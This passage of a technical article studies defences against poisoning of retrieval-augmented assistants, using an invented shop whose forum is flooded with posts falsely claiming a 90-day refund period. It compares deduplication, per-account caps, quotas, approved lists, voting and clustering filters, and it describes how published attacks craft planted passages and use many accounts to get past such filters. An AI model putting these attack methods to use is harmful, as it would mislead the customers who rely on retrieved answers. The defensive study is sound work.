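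Even when two chunks are identical, it matters which one the filter keeps. Suppose someone posts the text of a new policy on the forum before the loading software reaches the official page. A filter that keeps the first copy will store the text as a forum post, and a search of official documents will miss it. If the poster later deletes the post, a system that properly removes deleted posts will remove the only indexed copy of the policy.

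The shop can avoid these problems with a few rules:

- Never remove core policy because it matches something else. Remove the outside copy or keep both.
- Among official documents, apply the date filter before looking for repeats. Otherwise last year's 14-day page could displace the current one.
- Among forum posts, keep the version that the software saw first, since a later near-copy may be an altered one. An edited post counts as new.
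- Print the text once, with a list of the accounts that posted it.

The last rule is based on the table experiment, in which naming two accounts above a single table moved the models by only 6 points. The list also keeps information the shop would need in order to limit how much any one account contributes.

A filter can also count two chunks as different if their figures, dates or negatives differ. That would keep H1 from matching A1. But if the rule applied to all chunks, an attacker could put a different made-up order number in each copy of a chunk, and the filter would keep every copy. The shop should therefore apply the rule only when comparing a forum post with its own pages.

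### When repetition carries information

Suppose twelve customers each report that the sole came off the same model of running shoe. Their posts say nearly the same thing, so a filter that removes posts with similar meanings might keep only one, and the assistant might then report the problem as a single complaint. Here the repetition is the most useful information in the collection, because each post describes a separate event.

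The refund period is different, because the shop sets it. A thousand posts that give it as 90 days wouldn't make that true, so the assistant loses nothing by seeing the claim only once. Similarly, Schuster and colleagues note that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in their simple experiment, but they consider it inappropriate to do so without regard to source in a realistic system.

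The shop can use a broad filter for questions about its own rules and remove only exact copies for questions about customers' experience. To save space on the shoe question, it could keep two or three of the posts and add a line such as "12 similar posts from 12 accounts". The software should write that line from its own records. The count may still overstate how many people posted, since one person can open all twelve accounts.

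Honest near-duplicates can also differ in the one detail that matters. The shop might have refund pages for two countries that differ only in the country's name and the refund period, and sizing guides for two similar shoes might differ in a single row. For its own documents, the shop should use the filter to flag possible repeats and have a member of staff decide which to remove, since there are few enough to check by hand, unlike forum posts.

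### The shop's prompt after filtering

With P1 and P2 in their reserved slots, the shop could apply any of the filters below. The last two rows are best cases, in which the filter finds every reworded repeat and makes no mistakes.

| Repeats removed | Hostile chunks in the prompt | Chunks giving 90 days | Chunks giving 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Exact copies | 4 of 10 | 4 | 3 |
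| All reworded repeats, from any source | 1 of 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reworded repeats among forum posts only | 1 of 10 | 1 | 3 |

A filter that treats all sources alike also removes H1 and H2, because they repeat the policy's 30 days. This leaves one official page against one forum post, and only nine chunks in all, because the candidate list has run out. Comparing forum posts only with each other keeps the help centre's pages. It also limits the damage from false matches, because a mistake can remove an honest customer's post but never one of the shop's own documents.

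Until the shop has tested a threshold on its own posts, it should remove only exact copies. This removes A2 and A3 and brings back F1 and F2, the honest posts that the reserved slots displaced. Four of the ten chunks in the prompt are still hostile: B1 and three from account A (A1, A4 and A5). The attacker can regain the two lost slots by rewording A2 and A3, which takes a few minutes.

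## Limiting the share of each source

Three of the four hostile chunks still in the shop's prompt come from one forum account. A source cap limits how many slots one source can fill for each question. A class quota limits how many slots all sources of one kind, such as forum posts, can fill together. The software must be able to identify who wrote a post, but it doesn't have to evaluate what a chunk claims, so rewording a post doesn't help the attacker.

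### What counts as a source

A source is the party or collection responsible for a chunk. The index stores the source as a field, and the operator has to choose which field to count by.

| Unit | How an attacker gets another one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document or post | Writes another post | Treats five posts by one person as five sources |
| Account | Registers with another email address | Treats two accounts with one owner as two sources |
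| Website | Registers another domain | Treats everyone who writes on a shared site as one source |
| Verified owner, such as a customer with a paid order | Places another order | Leaves out honest people who haven't bought anything |

The cap's effectiveness depends mostly on how hard it is for an attacker to add another source. If each source may fill c slots, an attacker who wants n slots needs n / c sources, rounded up. Counting by post makes the cap useless, because A1, A4 and A5 are already three posts. Counting by account is better, but the shop's forum requires only an email address, so an attacker could register enough accounts to fill eight slots in a few minutes. If the shop counted only customers with a paid order, eight slots would take eight purchases. An attacker could return the goods for a refund, though, so only orders too old to return should qualify.

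A unit can also be too broad. If the whole forum were one source with a cap of one, A1 would take the only slot and shut out every honest customer. The shop therefore needs a different unit for each route into the index: accounts for the forum, domain owners for any web pages it collects, and the whole help centre as a single source with a high cap or no cap.

The loading software should fill in the source field from the forum's account records and never from the text, which an attacker can forge. Chunks with no recorded source should all count as one source called "unknown", or missing data would become a way around the cap.

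Each chunk should have one author. If a chunk held a whole thread and counted against everyone in it, an attacker could block an honest answer by replying underneath, because the attacker's account would already have reached its limit and the software would skip the thread. For the same reason, when several accounts have posted identical text, the chunk should count only against the account that posted it first.

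### What happened in web search

Search engines faced this problem long before RAG. Cutts (2011) recalls in *Google 2000 vs. Google 2011* that search engines often returned 50 results from one domain in 1999 and early 2000. In February 2000 Google, where he worked, began showing at most two results per hostname, the full name of a site such as news.example.com. Results improved at once, but within months people created extra hostnames under the same domain to get around the limit.

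Cutts printed the results of an October 2000 search for "buy domain name". Seven of the top ten came from one domain. They were spread over four hostnames, none of which appeared more than twice, so the page followed the rule even though one party held most of it. The owner of a domain can add hostnames freely, so the hostname was a poor unit for the limit.

Google later made it harder for one domain to fill a page of results, without setting a fixed limit. Search Engine Roundtable's *Clarification on Sub Domains in Google* describes a "damping factor" that makes a third result from a domain harder to rank, and a fourth harder still. Google deliberately allowed exceptions because, according to Cutts in *Subdomains and subdirectories*, someone who searches for "ibm" probably wants several pages from IBM's own site. One reader objected in the comments that photo hosts give each customer a separate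 subdomain, so counting by domain would lump unrelated people together.

In June 2019 Google announced that users should no longer see more than two listings from one site in the top results (Newcomb, 2019, *Google Is Changing Its Search Results. Here's What to Expect*). Subdomains would normally count as part of the main site. Google would make exceptions to both rules when it judged them relevant (TechSpot, 2019, *Google Search now stops sites from appearing more than twice*).

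Average site diversity across 10,000 keywords rose only from 90.23% to 90.72%, as measured by the search-marketing company Moz and reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Moz* (2019). Most pages already had little repetition, so there was little to remove. An average over ordinary searches also can't show how well a limit works on the few searches where somebody is trying to fill the results.

### Filling the slots

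The shop's software can apply the cap and the quota in one pass down the candidate list:

1. Fill the reserved slots with core policy and remove exact copies.
2. Take the highest-ranked chunk not yet considered, and look up its source and class.
3. Skip it if its source has reached the cap, if its class has reached the quota, or if it doesn't fit in the remaining token budget.
4. Otherwise, add it to the prompt and add one to the counts for its source and class.
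5. Repeat until the slots are full, the token budget is spent or the list runs out. Leave any spare slots empty.

Suppose each forum account may fill at most one slot, and the help centre, where only staff write, has no cap. The table shows how the eight unreserved slots are filled, first with the cap alone and then with both the cap and a quota of three forum posts.

| Rank | Chunk | Cap of one per account | Cap and forum quota of three |
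|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 (hostile) | Admit | Admit |
| 4 | H1 | Admit | Admit |
| 5 | A4 (hostile) | Skip, account A is full | Skip, account A is full |
| 6 | B1 (hostile) | Admit | Admit |
| 7 | A5 (hostile) | Skip, account A is full | Skip, account A is full |
| 8 | H2 | Admit | Admit |
| 9 | F1 | Admit | Admit |
| 10 | F2 | Admit | Skip, forum is full |
| 12 | B2 (hostile) | Skip, account B is full | Skip, both are full |
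| 13 | H3 | Admit | Admit |
| 15 | F3 | Admit | Skip, forum is full |
| 16 | H4 | Slots already full | Admit |
| 17 | H5 | Slots already full | Admit |

The cap cuts the number of hostile chunks from four to two. Two chunks now give a refund period of 90 days and three give 30 (P1, H1 and H2). Adding the quota still leaves two hostile chunks, because A1 and B1 rank above the honest forum posts and are selected first. The quota replaces F2 and F3, which are honest, with two help centre chunks that don't give a refund period, so against an attacker with two accounts it removes honest text and gives no added protection.

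Skipping also uses up candidates. With both limits, the software had to go down to rank 17 to fill the slots. If the shop had fetched only ten candidates, three slots would have stayed empty. If an attacker's posts filled the whole candidate list, the cap would reject nearly all of them, and there would be nothing from the help centre to use instead.

Fetching a separate candidate list for each class prevents this. The software could take the best 20 chunks from the help centre and the best 20 from the forum, merge them, and rerank the result. Some search software can also group results by a stored field and return only the best few from each group. Before relying on that feature, a developer should check whether it groups all matches or only a list the engine has already shortened.

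### One person with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. If the attacker in the shop posts each of the five distinct hostile texts from a different account, the cap of one per account removes none of them.

| Attacker's accounts | Limits | Hostile chunks in the prompt | Honest forum posts | Chunks giving 90 days | Chunks giving 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 4 of 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
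| Two | Cap | 2 of 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Two | Cap and quota | 2 of 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Five | Cap | 4 of 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Five | Cap and quota | 3 of 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

For an attacker who can write only on the forum, the most slots available are

hostile slots ≤ min(a × c, q, k − s)

where a is the number of accounts, c is the cap, q is the forum quota, k is the number of slots and s is the number of reserved slots the software has filled. The attacker can raise a by registering more accounts but can't change q. The quota therefore sets the limit that holds against everyone, and the cap makes that limit more expensive to reach.

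Lee and Kim designed their reworded texts to look like independent evidence, as texts posted from separate false accounts would. When those texts went through the reranker alongside genuine passages, the share of correct answers fell by 8.5 to 15.5 percentage points across five reader models and two retrievers, and the share of answers the attacker wanted rose by 13.5 to 20.9 points. None of the four filters they compared considers who wrote a passage. A cap would, but it would still admit all six texts if each came from a different account.

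In the last row of the table, the attacker has all three forum slots and honest customers have none. A smaller quota would reduce the number of hostile chunks but still leave honest customers without a slot. A second limit inside the quota could help, for example one that lets accounts less than 90 days old fill only one forum slot. If the attacker's five accounts are new and the honest users' are not, the forum slots go to A1, F1 and F2, and one chunk in ten is hostile. However, an attacker can register accounts and wait 90 days, and honest newcomers have to compete for a single slot until their accounts are old enough.

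The shop can also treat accounts with the same payment card or delivery address as one owner. This makes each false identity harder to create, but it will merge some honest people's accounts, because members of a household share both.

### Evidence that a cap would help

No published experiment appears to test a source cap directly against poisoned documents. The closest design is in *AGATE* (2026), a defence for agents that records the text an agent has read and checks where the agent sends it. Each source gets a fair share of the limited space for these records. When space runs short, a source that floods the agent displaces its own older records before it uses another source's share. This applies the principle of a source cap to storage rather than to the prompt.

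Experiments that vary the number of hostile passages give an indirect estimate. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) did this with 150 questions about UK building rules, split in half. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and wasn't a refusal.

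| Hostile passages per question | Attack succeeded (first half / second half) | Correct value missing (first half / second half) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% / 10.7% | 40.4% / 33.8% |
| 3 | 17.3% / 15.1% | 49.3% / 46.2% |
| 5 | 21.8% / 26.7% | 60.0% / 62.2% |

A cap of one would cut an account's five passages to one, which in this experiment would have reduced the share of answers without the correct value by a third to a half. The benefit could be larger in the shop, because the hostile passages in He's system appeared beside the genuine ones instead of pushing them out. The older *PoisonedRAG* results, in which attack success rose steeply with the number of hostile texts, support the same conclusion.

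The gain from a cap depends on what fills the slots it frees. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do security work, found that agents adopted far fewer false claims when they retrieved from several sources and correct competing documents existed. Many of the attacks had worked because nothing in the context contradicted them. In the shop, the freed slots go to H3 and F3, which don't mention the refund period. The cap works there by removing 90-day claims, while P1, H1 and H2 contradict the 90-day period.

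### Attacks that need one document

Any cap above zero admits at least one chunk from an attacker, and researchers have designed attacks that need only one. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) plants one document per question, with a passage of at most 100 words. The passage asserts the false answer, uses the main terms from the question, claims that the correct answer is an error in older sources and explains how it arose, and ends by citing an official record. In the paper's example, a television season has 23 episodes, but the planted text claims that there were 24 and that earlier summaries counted a two-part finale as one.

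They tested 100 questions from each of three question sets, and kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. The prompt contained five passages. Their attack succeeded in 31% to 94% of cases across the eight reader models and three question sets. The table shows some of the results on Natural Questions, alongside those of two other attacks that also use one document.

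| Reader model | DenialRAG | Correct answer presented as outdated | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 77% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79% | 83% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 76% | 54% |

GPT-5.5 resisted DenialRAG better than the other models but still gave the false answer to three quarters of the questions under a different attack. As with *PoisonedRAG*, these figures may be somewhat too high, because any output containing the false answer counted as a successful attack.

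*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer document that states the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and lists up to 15 authorities that supposedly agree. The attack succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases with four small reader models. The higher figures are weak evidence about single-document attacks because the Natural Questions index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 hostile ones. Nearly half of the retrieved passages were therefore hostile, though many targeted other questions.

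The MS MARCO results are more informative because that index had 9,139 genuine passages. At least one hostile document reached the prompt for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%, so it seems to have worked nearly every time a hostile document was retrieved. These figures come from a single run, and the index still held far fewer genuine passages than the full MS MARCO collection.

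In the shop, such a post might claim that the refund period changed from 30 days to 90 in the spring and that some help pages are out of date. P1, H1 and H2 would then look like the outdated pages it describes. He tested something similar by planting false amendment notices for three building rules. All 18 answers repeated the false value and claimed that a 2026 amendment had replaced the original. The strict scoring recorded no successes because the answers still mentioned the original value, but a builder reading them would have used the false one.

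Defences applied when the model answers gave uneven protection. On Natural Questions, telling the model to be sceptical of retrieved text cut DenialRAG's success rate from 69% to 19% with GPT-5.2, but only from 89% to 86% with Mistral 7B. Having the model check passages against its own knowledge cut the rate to 8% with GPT-5.2 and 77% with Mistral 7B. That check wouldn't help the shop much, because a model is unlikely to have learned the shop's refund period in training. Voting across passages was more consistent, though it still left attack success rates above 30% in some HotpotQA tests.

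A more specific precaution is to tell the reader model that a change of policy can come only from the policy library. This instruction and the start date in P1's label together give the model a reason to reject the story about the spring. None of these studies tested the instruction.

### Lists of approved documents

For questions where one false post could cause a large loss, the shop can set the forum quota to zero and admit only documents on an approved list. The list records each document's name and a hash of its contents, so the software can detect unlisted documents and altered copies.

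He tested such a list in LightRAG, which retrieves ordinary chunks and also builds a graph of the people, objects and rules that the documents mention. The software gave a chunk one point if its file was on the list and another if its hash matched, and took one point away if it couldn't trace the chunk to the list. Official chunks therefore scored 2, while planted chunks scored −1 and were pushed out of the context. The attack targeted the graph and used five passages per question. Its success rate fell from 15.7% to 2.3%, and accuracy on the attacked questions rose from 42% to 86%, without any refusals.

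In one configuration, the filter did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean questions, but a version with a different graph search reduced it by 32 percentage points. An operator would need to measure the effect on accuracy in its own system.

The few attacks that still worked did so without the planted chunks. When LightRAG builds its graph, a language model writes descriptions of each item and relationship, and these descriptions carry no record of the documents they came from. He examined the full prompt for two of the remaining successes and found the false claim in the graph descriptions both times. A source cap would also miss this text, since the software can't count text against a source it hasn't recorded. Any summary that enters the prompt needs a list of the documents behind it, and the software should rebuild or drop the summary when one of those documents isn't allowed.

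The same gap hid how much accuracy the system can lose when a genuine document is missing from the approved list. He added a genuine amendment to the collection and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 with the amendment on the list, and 17 when it was indexed but not on the list. In that last case the filter blocked the amendment's chunks, but its wording still reached the prompt through the graph. In a system with no graph, leaving the amendment off the list would probably have lowered the score to about 3. Adding new policies to the list therefore has to be part of publishing them.

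There is also a theoretical reason to record sources when text arrives. *SMSR* (2026) proves that a filter that judges only content at retrieval time can't guarantee protection against an attacker with unlimited resources. The attacker can add one false sentence to a long, fluent text on the right subject, which barely changes the text's embedding. Some text of this kind will pass whatever threshold the filter uses. This result covers the worst case, so content filters may still catch most attacks.

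*SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for agents' memory, uses the record of how a text arrived to decide how much authority it can have. Text from outside can describe things, but it can't support requests that need more authority unless a person with that authority endorses it. Repeating a text doesn't give it more authority. Under this rule, the shop's assistant could use a forum post as a report of what happened to a customer, but never to set the refund period. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't alter the record.

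*Utility Under Attack* (2026) distinguishes getting a label right from how useful a correct label is when the text is harmful. A1 is correctly labelled as a forum post, but that doesn't determine whether its claim is true. Text can also lose its label when it passes through a trusted source, which researchers call laundering. If support staff summarise popular forum threads in the help centre, the 90-day claim could reappear there with an official label and no cap. Staff should check such summaries against the policy before publishing them.

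### When one source has the answer

Caps remove honest text whenever one source has several useful passages. For example, a customer who has repaired a broken zip might explain the repair across four forum posts, and a cap of one post per author would leave the assistant with only one of those posts.

How many chunks a cap discards depends heavily on the unit being capped and on the collection. In *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), ten retrieved chunks came from eight or nine documents in collections of short documents, so a cap of one chunk per document would discard one or two. In collections of long documents, the ten chunks came from only four or five, so the same cap would discard about half.

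Web answers are usually more varied. In *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), ChatGPT cited an average of 17.8 pages from 15.2 domains per question, and Perplexity cited 10.0 pages from 8.4. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that the most-cited domain supplied less than 30% of the citations for about 95.3% of questions, and half or more for only 0.8%. A 30% cap would therefore seldom affect services like these. But these figures come from citations in finished answers, so they don't show how concentrated the candidate lists were. A company's own collection, with a few long manuals, is likely to be much more concentrated.

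The shop could give sources it trusts a soft limit, like Google's damping factor. One version multiplies a chunk's score by 0.9 for each chunk already admitted from the same source. A source's second chunk with a score of 0.86 then drops to 0.774, behind a chunk from a new source at 0.80. A long repair guide can still take several slots if nothing else is nearly as relevant. This works only if the scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by 0.9 raises it. Some rerankers produce negative scores.

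Accounts that anyone can open, such as forum accounts, need a hard cap, because a soft limit sets no fixed maximum. If an attacker's posts all score 0.95 and the best chunk from an honest source scores 0.60, five of the attacker's posts enter the context before the honest one.

The forum quota can vary with the question instead. *Poisoned Playbooks* describes how restricting an agent to trusted sources protects it but makes it less useful where it most needs outside knowledge. The shop's policy search gives some indication of which questions need that knowledge. When the search finds a closely matching policy, the software can allow three forum posts, or none if a mistake would be expensive. When it finds no match, as with the broken zip, the software can let the forum fill most of the prompt and raise the cap to four for long-standing accounts. Forum posts can't change which limit applies,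 because that depends only on the customer's question and the official documents.

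## Deciding what agreement between chunks is worth

The shop reserves slots for policy, removes exact copies and limits each forum account to one slot. Its prompt still contains three chunks that give a refund period of 30 days and two that give 90, and the assistant has to choose one figure. Researchers have proposed two kinds of defence that interpret agreement between chunks in opposite ways. Voting methods treat agreement as support and accept the claim that most chunks share. Clustering methods treat unusually close agreement as a sign that one party wrote several of the chunks, and remove them.

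### A plain vote on the refund period

In a plain vote, the software asks the reader model the customer's question once for each chunk, with no other chunk in the prompt, and counts how many answers give each refund period. It leaves out chunks that give no period, such as F1 and P2.

| Limits in force | Votes for 90 days | Votes for 30 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain top 10) | 6 | 2 | 90 days |
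| Policy reserved and exact copies removed | 4 | 3 | 90 days |
| The same, with a cap of one slot per account | 2 | 3 | 30 days |

Voting among the chunks doesn't help when an attacker has crowded the prompt with their own. In the first two rows, the vote gives the attacker's answer every time, whereas a model that read all the chunks together might have noticed the official label on P1.

Its advantage is that no chunk can get more than one vote. The model also reads each chunk alone, so a post that calls the help pages outdated can't affect how the model reads H1.

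### How RobustRAG combines separate answers

Counting is easy when every answer is a number of days. It is harder when one answer is "Mount Everest" and another is "Everest is the highest". Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed a system called RobustRAG that extends voting to answers in free text:

1. Split the k retrieved chunks into groups of ω neighbours on the ranked list. The default is ω = 1, so each chunk is its own group.
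2. Ask the model the question once per group, and tell it to reply "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
3. Discard those replies. Extract the keywords from each of the n remaining answers, and count how many answers contain each keyword.
4. Keep the keywords that appear in at least μ answers, where μ is the smaller of α × n and β.
5. Give the model the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without any chunks, and have it write the final answer.

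Because the third step counts a keyword once per answer, a hostile chunk gains nothing by making the model repeat "90 days" fifty times.

Setting the threshold takes care when few chunks answer the question. For short answers, the researchers set α to 0.2 and β to 3. In the shop, five chunks give a refund period, so μ is 0.2 × 5, or 1, and both "30 days" and "90 days" survive. The final prompt lists them without their counts, so the model could pick either one. With α at 0.5, μ would be 2.5 and only "30 days" would survive. The shop would do better with the plain vote for a question like this, since software can compare numbers directly.

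A second version of RobustRAG works while the model is writing. For each new token, the software gets the model's probabilities for each group separately, adds them up, and picks the token with the highest total. A probability can't exceed 1, so one hostile group can add at most 1 to any token's total. When the top two totals are close, the software can use the token that the model would choose with no retrieved text. This version suits long answers, which would lose too much if reduced to keywords, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

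### What the certificate promises

Most defences are tested against particular attacks, and the results may not hold against a better one. Xiang and colleagues instead calculate the worst answer any attacker could cause with a given number of hostile chunks, k′. The attacker may write anything in those chunks, put them at any rank, and know every detail of the defence.

The calculation is simplest for a plain vote. Suppose the genuine chunks alone give the winning answer v more votes than the runner-up. An attacker with k′ chunks can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the result can't change if

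v > k′

For the keyword version, the researchers sort keywords into three groups: those that will survive whatever the attacker does, those that cannot survive, and those whose survival the attacker controls. They run the model on every possible combination of keywords from the third group and record the worst answer. If that group has more than about 15 keywords, they stop and count the question as unprotected.

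Certified accuracy is the share of test questions on which even the worst answer is correct. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with ten chunks. In the certified column, one of the ten is hostile. The short-answer rows use the keyword version.

| Question set | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
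| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |

On about a third of the short-answer questions, an attacker who controls one retrieved chunk cannot make the answer wrong, whatever they write in it. Ordinary RAG has no certified accuracy, because one chunk can determine its whole answer.

RobustRAG did much better against real attacks than its certificate guarantees. With one hostile chunk in ten, prompt injection and *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 37% to 97% of short-answer questions against ordinary RAG, and on at most 15% against RobustRAG. The certified figures are lower because they also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. They fall as the number of hostile chunks (k′) rises, reaching zero at five of the ten.

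These models are old, and each test used only 100 questions. An operator can use the certificate to measure a design before deploying it, but not to check whether a live prompt is safe, because the calculation needs the right answer and the genuine chunks.

### Turning source limits into a guarantee

Xiang and colleagues assume that k′ is small because a search engine is unlikely to rank many hostile pages highly. The shop's retriever ranked six hostile posts in its top ten, so the shop can't assume that. It can enforce a small k′ with source limits. If an attacker controls a sources and each may fill c slots, the guarantee requires

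a × c ≤ k′

where k′ is now the largest number of hostile chunks that the vote tolerates. With a forum quota of q slots, the condition becomes min(a × c, q) ≤ k′.

In the shop, three genuine chunks (P1, H1 and H2) vote for 30 days and none vote for any other period. With a lead of three, 30 days still wins against two hostile chunks.

| Attacker's accounts | Cap per account | Forum quota | Most hostile chunks | Worst result |
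|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | None | 2 | 3 to 2 for 30 days |
| Three | 1 | None | 3 | 3 to 3, a tie |
| Five | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 to 3, a tie |
| Any number | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 to 2 for 30 days |

The cap alone protects the shop only against an attacker with at most two accounts. A quota of two forum slots protects it however many accounts the attacker opens, but it also lets an attacker fill both slots and shut out honest customers.

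This guarantee holds only if the genuine votes reach the prompt, which is another reason to fetch a separate candidate list for the help centre. The lead also shrinks when an honest customer makes a mistake. If F1's author wrongly remembered 90 days, the genuine vote would be three to one, and the shop could tolerate only one hostile chunk. If P1 were the only chunk with the rule, a single hostile chunk would produce a tie.

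The three votes for 30 days aren't independent evidence, because the help centre copied its figure from the refund policy. If the shop gave every source one vote, the policy and the help centre would tie two to two with accounts A and B. Voting is therefore a poor way to decide a rule that the shop itself sets. It is more useful for questions with no official answer, such as whether a shoe runs small, where the shop can sensibly count one vote per established account.

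### Where voting breaks down

Two later systems build on RobustRAG. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) compares the answers the model gives from separate chunks and selects the largest set with no contradictions, giving more weight to more reliable chunks. The weights would help the shop only if they reflected who wrote each chunk, since weights based on search rank would favour A1. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples subsets of the retrieved passages and combines them using the positions of their embeddings. Both offer guarantees under stated assumptions, so an operator should check how many hostile chunks those assumptions allow.

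Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested voting where an attacker can win a majority. For each of 1,000 Natural Questions items, they had a model write three short passages that supported the same wrong answer in different words. They added these to the pool from which the retriever chose five passages, and repeated the test with four random seeds. At least one hostile passage reached the prompt 94.1% of the time, and all three did 52.9% of the time.

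With short answers, the largest set of chunks without contradictions is the set that shares the most common answer, so the tested versions of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG gave identical results. When at least one hostile passage reached the prompt, the attack succeeded 51.2% of the time with voting and 57.6% with no defence. Voting also cut accuracy on clean questions from 32.8% to 21.6%. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded slightly more often with RobustRAG (75.1%) than with no defence (73.5%).

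The attack beat the vote 22.8% of the time with one hostile passage in the prompt and 51.9% of the time with two out of five. The other three chunks often gave no answer or different ones, so two matching answers were enough to win. An operator therefore can't judge safety by checking that hostile chunks are outnumbered. This is consistent with the certificates, which depend on the lead among useful genuine answers.

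More chunks helped, as the condition predicts. When Li and colleagues raised the number of chunks from five to 20 but kept the number of hostile passages at three, the attack succeeded 20.5% of the time against RobustRAG, compared with 51.7% without a defence. But without a limit on each source, an attacker could plant more passages.

### Checking claims against other sources

Agreement can also be a condition for using a claim at all. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, divide the work among several model-based agents, only one of which reads the retrieved documents. That agent reduces each document to short claims with a record of their source. A second agent gives each claim a risk score,

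R = I × (1 − S)

where I measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. The system rejects claims that score above 0.65. A third agent checks whether the remaining claims can answer the question, and a fourth writes the answer from them without ever seeing the documents.

The Cordon-MAS paper compares its system with others on 50 questions from each of five sets, with one hostile document planted per question. The attack succeeded on 27.5% of questions with ordinary RAG, 26.0% with a filter called TrustRAG, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS. Part of the gain came from declining to answer, which Cordon-MAS did on 40% of questions even without an attack. In that no-attack test, it was right more often than ordinary RAG when it answered, but it correctly answered only about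 49% of all questions, compared with about 53% for ordinary RAG.

Separating reading from writing seems to matter. In a test on two of the sets, the researchers prompted an ordinary model to check the documents for contradictions and ignore suspicious ones. The attack's success rate fell only from 34% to 24%, and the model sometimes noted a contradiction while reasoning, then endorsed the false claim anyway.

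An attacker with several documents can supply the agreement that the audit checks for. When the planted documents supported each other, 70.3% got past the audit. In the shop, B1 would support A1. The score also penalises a rule that appears in only one official document, because such a rule, like a lone hostile post, has no outside support and a large effect on the answer. The shop would have to exempt core policy from the audit.

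### Treating close agreement as a warning

Hostile chunks have to be relevant enough to rank well and similar enough to support one claim. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, use this to find them. In 896 of the 900 attacked questions they examined, the hostile documents were closer to each other in the embedding space, on average, than to the genuine ones. GuardRAG works in three stages:

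1. Fetch ten candidates instead of five. When two have an embedding similarity of 0.98 or more, keep only the higher-ranked one.
2. Measure the distance from each candidate to its nearest neighbour, sort these distances, and find the largest gap between consecutive values. The middle of that gap becomes the threshold for grouping candidates. If the threshold exceeds a fixed limit, taken from ordinary searches, form no groups.
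3. Score every group of three or more by multiplying its relevance to the question, the logarithm of its size plus one, and its compactness. Remove the group with the highest score and pass the rest to the reader model.

The threshold adapts to each question because some subjects produce more similar text than others. A fixed threshold either missed many hostile documents or removed many genuine ones.

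Jiao and colleagues compared GuardRAG with the voting methods on 100 questions from each of three sets, giving every system the same ten candidates. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three sets.

| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 hostile | GPT-4o, 5 hostile | Llama 2 13B, 3 hostile | Llama 2 13B, 5 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 33% | 28% | 70% |
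| ReliabilityRAG | 17% | 41% | 15% | 40% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

RobustRAG gave GPT-4o no protection in this test, and both voting methods got worse as the number of hostile documents rose. GuardRAG did not get worse, because a larger hostile group is easier to find. Most of its effect came from removing groups of documents. With three hostile documents on HotpotQA, fetching ten candidates instead of five cut the attack success rate only from 76% to 74%, while removing a group from the original five cut it to 8%.

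Li and colleagues' own defence, CoordGuard, looks for the same pattern with a different measure. For each pair of retrieved chunks, it multiplies their similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the question:

W(i, j) = S(i, j) × min(s(i), s(j))

Two chunks about shoe sizes therefore score low on a question about refunds, however similar they are to each other. The software links pairs that score unusually high for that question and groups the linked chunks. In one mode it always removes the highest-scoring group, while in the other, called the gate, it removes that group only if its score exceeds a threshold set from clean searches.

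The next table shows how the number of hostile chunks among five affects each approach. The voting figures come from ordinary runs grouped by how many hostile chunks were retrieved, while the other columns come from runs that fixed the number, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Hostile chunks out of five | No defence | Voting | Always remove the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 22.8% | 21.3% |
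| 2 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.1% | 8.1% |

Voting works best against a single hostile chunk and grouping works best against several, so a system might use both. Source limits, however, reduce the number of chunks a grouping filter can compare. After the shop's cap, only A1 and B1 remain of the attacker's posts, too few for GuardRAG to remove. It might instead remove P1, H1 and H2, which could be the only group of three left. If the shop uses such a filter, it should apply it to the candidate list before the cap, and only to forum posts.

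### False alarms on honest agreement

GuardRAG and CoordGuard measure how similar chunks are, which doesn't show which chunks are true. In the invented example used earlier for maximal marginal relevance, A1 has a similarity of 0.92 with A4, which repeats its claim, and 0.90 with H1, which contradicts it. These similarities correspond to distances of 0.40 and 0.45 in GuardRAG's measure. A threshold would have to fall in that narrow gap to group A1 with A4 and leave H1 out.

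In a similar example from Jiao and colleagues' tests, the question was which county in Pennsylvania contains the town of Macungie. Five hostile passages said Montgomery and four genuine ones said Lehigh. GuardRAG put all nine in one group and removed them, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The model still answered correctly, presumably because it had learned the answer in training, but it couldn't do that with the shop's refund period.

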